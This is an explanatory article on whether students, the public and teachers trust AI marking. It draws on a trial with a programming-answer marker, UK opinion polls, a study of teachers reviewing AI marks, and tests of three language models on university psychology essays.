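The researchers had 81 randomly chosen students read that the marker was about as accurate as a human, that it judged the overall meaning of an answer rather than looking for keywords, that its developers had used real students' answers, and that it was occasionally wrong. These students also took a short quiz on what they had read. They could see beside each question how often the marker had been right in earlier tests. The other 74 students knew only that an AI system was marking their work.

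The information was meant to correct some mistaken beliefs about automatic marking. In 2021 Hsu and colleagues had found that students thought an automatic marker looked only for keywords, marked more answers wrong than a human would, and had been developed without using real students' answers. These beliefs often led to poor strategies. For example, a student who thinks the software counts keywords may pack them in and forget to explain what the code does.

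After the exercise, students rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives the average ratings for five of them. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the information had no effect.

| Statement | Told about the marker | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marking was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.027 |
| The feedback helped me improve my explanations | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
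| I would like this marker's feedback when preparing for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| I would like this marker to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| I would rather wait a week for a human's feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.98 |

Students who knew more about the marker thought it was more accurate, but they were no more willing to let it grade their exams. The effect on perceived accuracy is weak evidence of greater trust, because the students had just read that the marker was accurate and answered a quiz question about it, so some may have repeated what they had learned. With nine statements to compare, there was also up to about a one in five chance that at least one would produce a p-value this low even if the information had no effect.

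Despite the exam result, both groups were fairly willing to let AI grade them, with averages of about 0.8. Their course already used a simpler automatic marker, staff checked its decisions in exams, and students could appeal. Students may have assumed that a person would check the new marker's decisions too. One student wrote that the marker was useful for feedback "but should not be relied upon".

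More than a quarter of the students who commented complained that the marker was too strict, with similar proportions in both groups. "I was getting marked off for missing one word in my answer," one student wrote. Knowing that a marker is usually accurate does not help much when a student thinks it has just made a mistake.

### Opposition in opinion polls

The public seems much less enthusiastic. In a June 2025 YouGov survey of 2,221 UK adults, 62% opposed teachers using AI to mark coursework and 27% supported it, Tes reported. But 59% supported teachers using AI for administrative tasks such as lesson planning, according to The Independent.

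The evidence about students' opinions is limited. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), an article on a British higher education website, reports that students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should be able to use AI in marking, but gives no figures. Its writer, Jim Dickinson, doubts that such questions are useful because they do not specify the kind of marking or whether a person will take part. Copeland's *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (2026) cites studies in South Africa and South Korea in which students distrusted AI as a grader.

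In a December 2024 poll reported in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), 34% of 1,041 British undergraduates said they would put more effort into exams assessed by AI, 29% said less and 27% said the same. These answers do not measure approval, since one student might work harder because she trusts AI to notice good work, and another because she fears it will mark her down for every slip.

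### Why the answers differ

The wording of a question can make a large difference. In a 2020 survey for Ofqual, only 26% of respondents were happy for AI to mark exams, Tes reported, but 42% were happy for it to check the accuracy of marking (Say, 2020, *Ofqual survey shows mixed attitudes to AI in exam marking*). The survey predates ChatGPT, so the percentages are out of date, but the distinction between marking and checking still matters.

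The name of a marking system may also affect how much people trust it. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a study at three English universities, included focus groups with 11 students and 14 staff. Some participants thought people would have more confidence in "a specialised marking tool" with high reliability than in "AI marking". A university that changed only the name would be hiding its use of AI, which students wanted to know about.

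Students also had much less at stake in the American trial than they would in an exam. A marking mistake in an extra-credit exercise does almost no harm, and the student can reword the answer and try again. In their comments, several students accepted the marker for practice but wanted a person to check real grades. The adults in the 2025 poll, by contrast, answered a question about coursework, which can count towards a qualification.

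The effect of experience with AI marking is harder to assess. The American students had just used the marker and often praised its instant feedback. But the Chinese students probably had little experience of AI marking and still preferred it, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain opposition.

Students who use AI may not want it to judge them. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95% of British undergraduates used AI in some way. The share put off using it for their studies by false results fell from 51% to 35% in a year, but 42% were put off by the risk that their university would accuse them of cheating. Some students worried that detection software would flag essays they had written themselves, and that fear could easily make them suspicious of an AI marker too.

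Perhaps the most important difference is the human alternative students had in mind. The Chinese students compared AI with a teacher who might have favourites and might not explain the grade. The American students were asked whether they would rather wait a week for a person's feedback. Orgill and colleagues conclude that the American students preferred instant feedback from the AI marker, but the averages were very close to zero, which suggests that the students were evenly divided.

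Students in the English focus groups compared AI with a lecturer who knew them and discussed their ideas with them. Some said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One from Manchester said that a student who worked hard on an essay and got terrible feedback from AI might feel that nobody "of importance" had received the essay. This complaint is close to the implied contractual sense of fairness, and a more accurate AI marker would not resolve it, because these students expected their lecturers' attention as part of their education.

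However, people do not fully trust human marking. In Ofqual's *Perceptions of GCSEs, A levels, and Applied General qualifications in England* (2026), only about half of respondents agreed that the system of marking reviews and appeals was fair. If a poll question about AI marking does not describe the alternative, respondents can compare AI with an ideal human marker who reads every script carefully and never gets tired.

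The difficulty of the work may also affect trust, so a student might trust software to judge two sentences about a piece of code but not a long argument. Orgill and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a language model marked mathematical proofs about as accurately as people did. Students with access to it wrote proofs that scored 11% higher, but only about half were satisfied with it, and they preferred human marking.

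These views can be consistent. A student could welcome instant AI feedback on a practice exercise and trust AI more than a teacher who has favourites, yet object if AI alone decided her degree.

### What teachers think, and what they do

Teachers have been wary too. In the 2020 survey for Ofqual, six in ten teachers and 58% of head teachers were unhappy with the idea of AI marking exams. Staff in the OpRaise focus groups suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs rather than improve teaching. They also valued what they learned about students from reading their work.

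Marking takes a lot of time. Copeland, who works in quality assurance at a business school, calculates that an instructor who sets 50 students a 1,500-word essay and writes 200 words of feedback on each essay has to read or write 85,000 words. A common proposal is for AI to suggest a mark and a teacher to check it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how well teachers catch marking errors by asking 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's work with an incorrect mark of 5/10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that AI had. Some reviewed work that deserved a higher mark, and others reviewed work that deserved a lower one.

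Wonkhe reports that teachers corrected overly generous marks equally well whether they thought the marks came from AI or a colleague. When a mark was too harsh, those who thought it came from AI ended up 22% further from the correct mark than those who thought it came from a colleague (1.22 marks away instead of 1, for example). The difference is small for one piece of work, but it always lowers the student's mark.

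Teachers deferred to AI only when it marked harshly, so the title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is broader than this result supports. They may have assumed that software, unlike a colleague, could not be in a bad mood. The experiment also shows that what teachers say about AI marking in a survey may be a poor guide to how carefully they would check it.

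In a January 2026 working paper quoted by Wonkhe, Ofqual warned that people who review AI's marks may do so uncritically. Having a person mark the work without seeing AI's mark avoids this problem. But Ofqual also pointed out that having a person properly review every answer saves no time.

Dickinson argues that a lecturer who merely approves an AI's mark may give the student new grounds for a complaint. The body that hears complaints against universities in England and Wales cannot overrule an examiner's academic judgement, but it can ask whether an expert actually made one.

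### Do AI markers deserve students' trust?

OpRaise tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 761 psychology essays that students had written for real assessments. It combined the three models' marks and compared the result with the official mark out of 100. The table also gives the share of essays that AI and the human markers put in the same degree class, such as a First or an upper second.

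| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 |

Human markers often disagree about essays too. By one measure, AI agreed with the Cambridge markers almost as well as two people would be expected to agree. It did worse at the other two universities, so the Cambridge figures offer little reassurance to a student at Manchester Metropolitan. The results apply only to the three models tested, and newer ones may do better.

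The models gave too many middling marks. When a human marker gave an essay 75, the models usually gave it several marks less, which could turn a First into an upper second. They usually gave several marks more to an essay that a human had given 50.

AI also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary, although these features had little relation to the human marks. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes this as rewarding "style over substance". Students were wrong to believe that the programming marker counted keywords, but this result gives some support to the suspicion that AI essay markers over-reward fluent writing.

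The Chinese students' confidence in AI was also partly justified if they were thinking of consistency. When OpRaise had 100 essays marked again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. But consistent marks can still be wrong. All three models agreed on the degree class for only 56% of the essays, so a university's choice of model could affect a student's result. Focus group participants were less tolerant of such differences between AI systems than between human markers.

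GPT-4 did better on programming answers. It marked 86% of them correctly in an earlier test, and Orgill and colleagues aimed for at least 80% on each of their questions. This accuracy is probably good enough for practice. But in an exam with ten such questions, a marker with 86% accuracy has about a 22% chance of marking all ten correctly, if its mistakes are independent. The students who were willing to let GPT-4 grade their exams would have needed the staff checks that their course provided.

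Generous marking could make an AI marker more popular than it deserves. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a journal study in which tools such as ChatGPT typically gave higher marks than people. If students judge a marker partly by their own results, as the Mechanical Turk workers did, many would probably call such a tool fair. The strongest students might still object, because the models in the OpRaise study tended to mark the best essays down.
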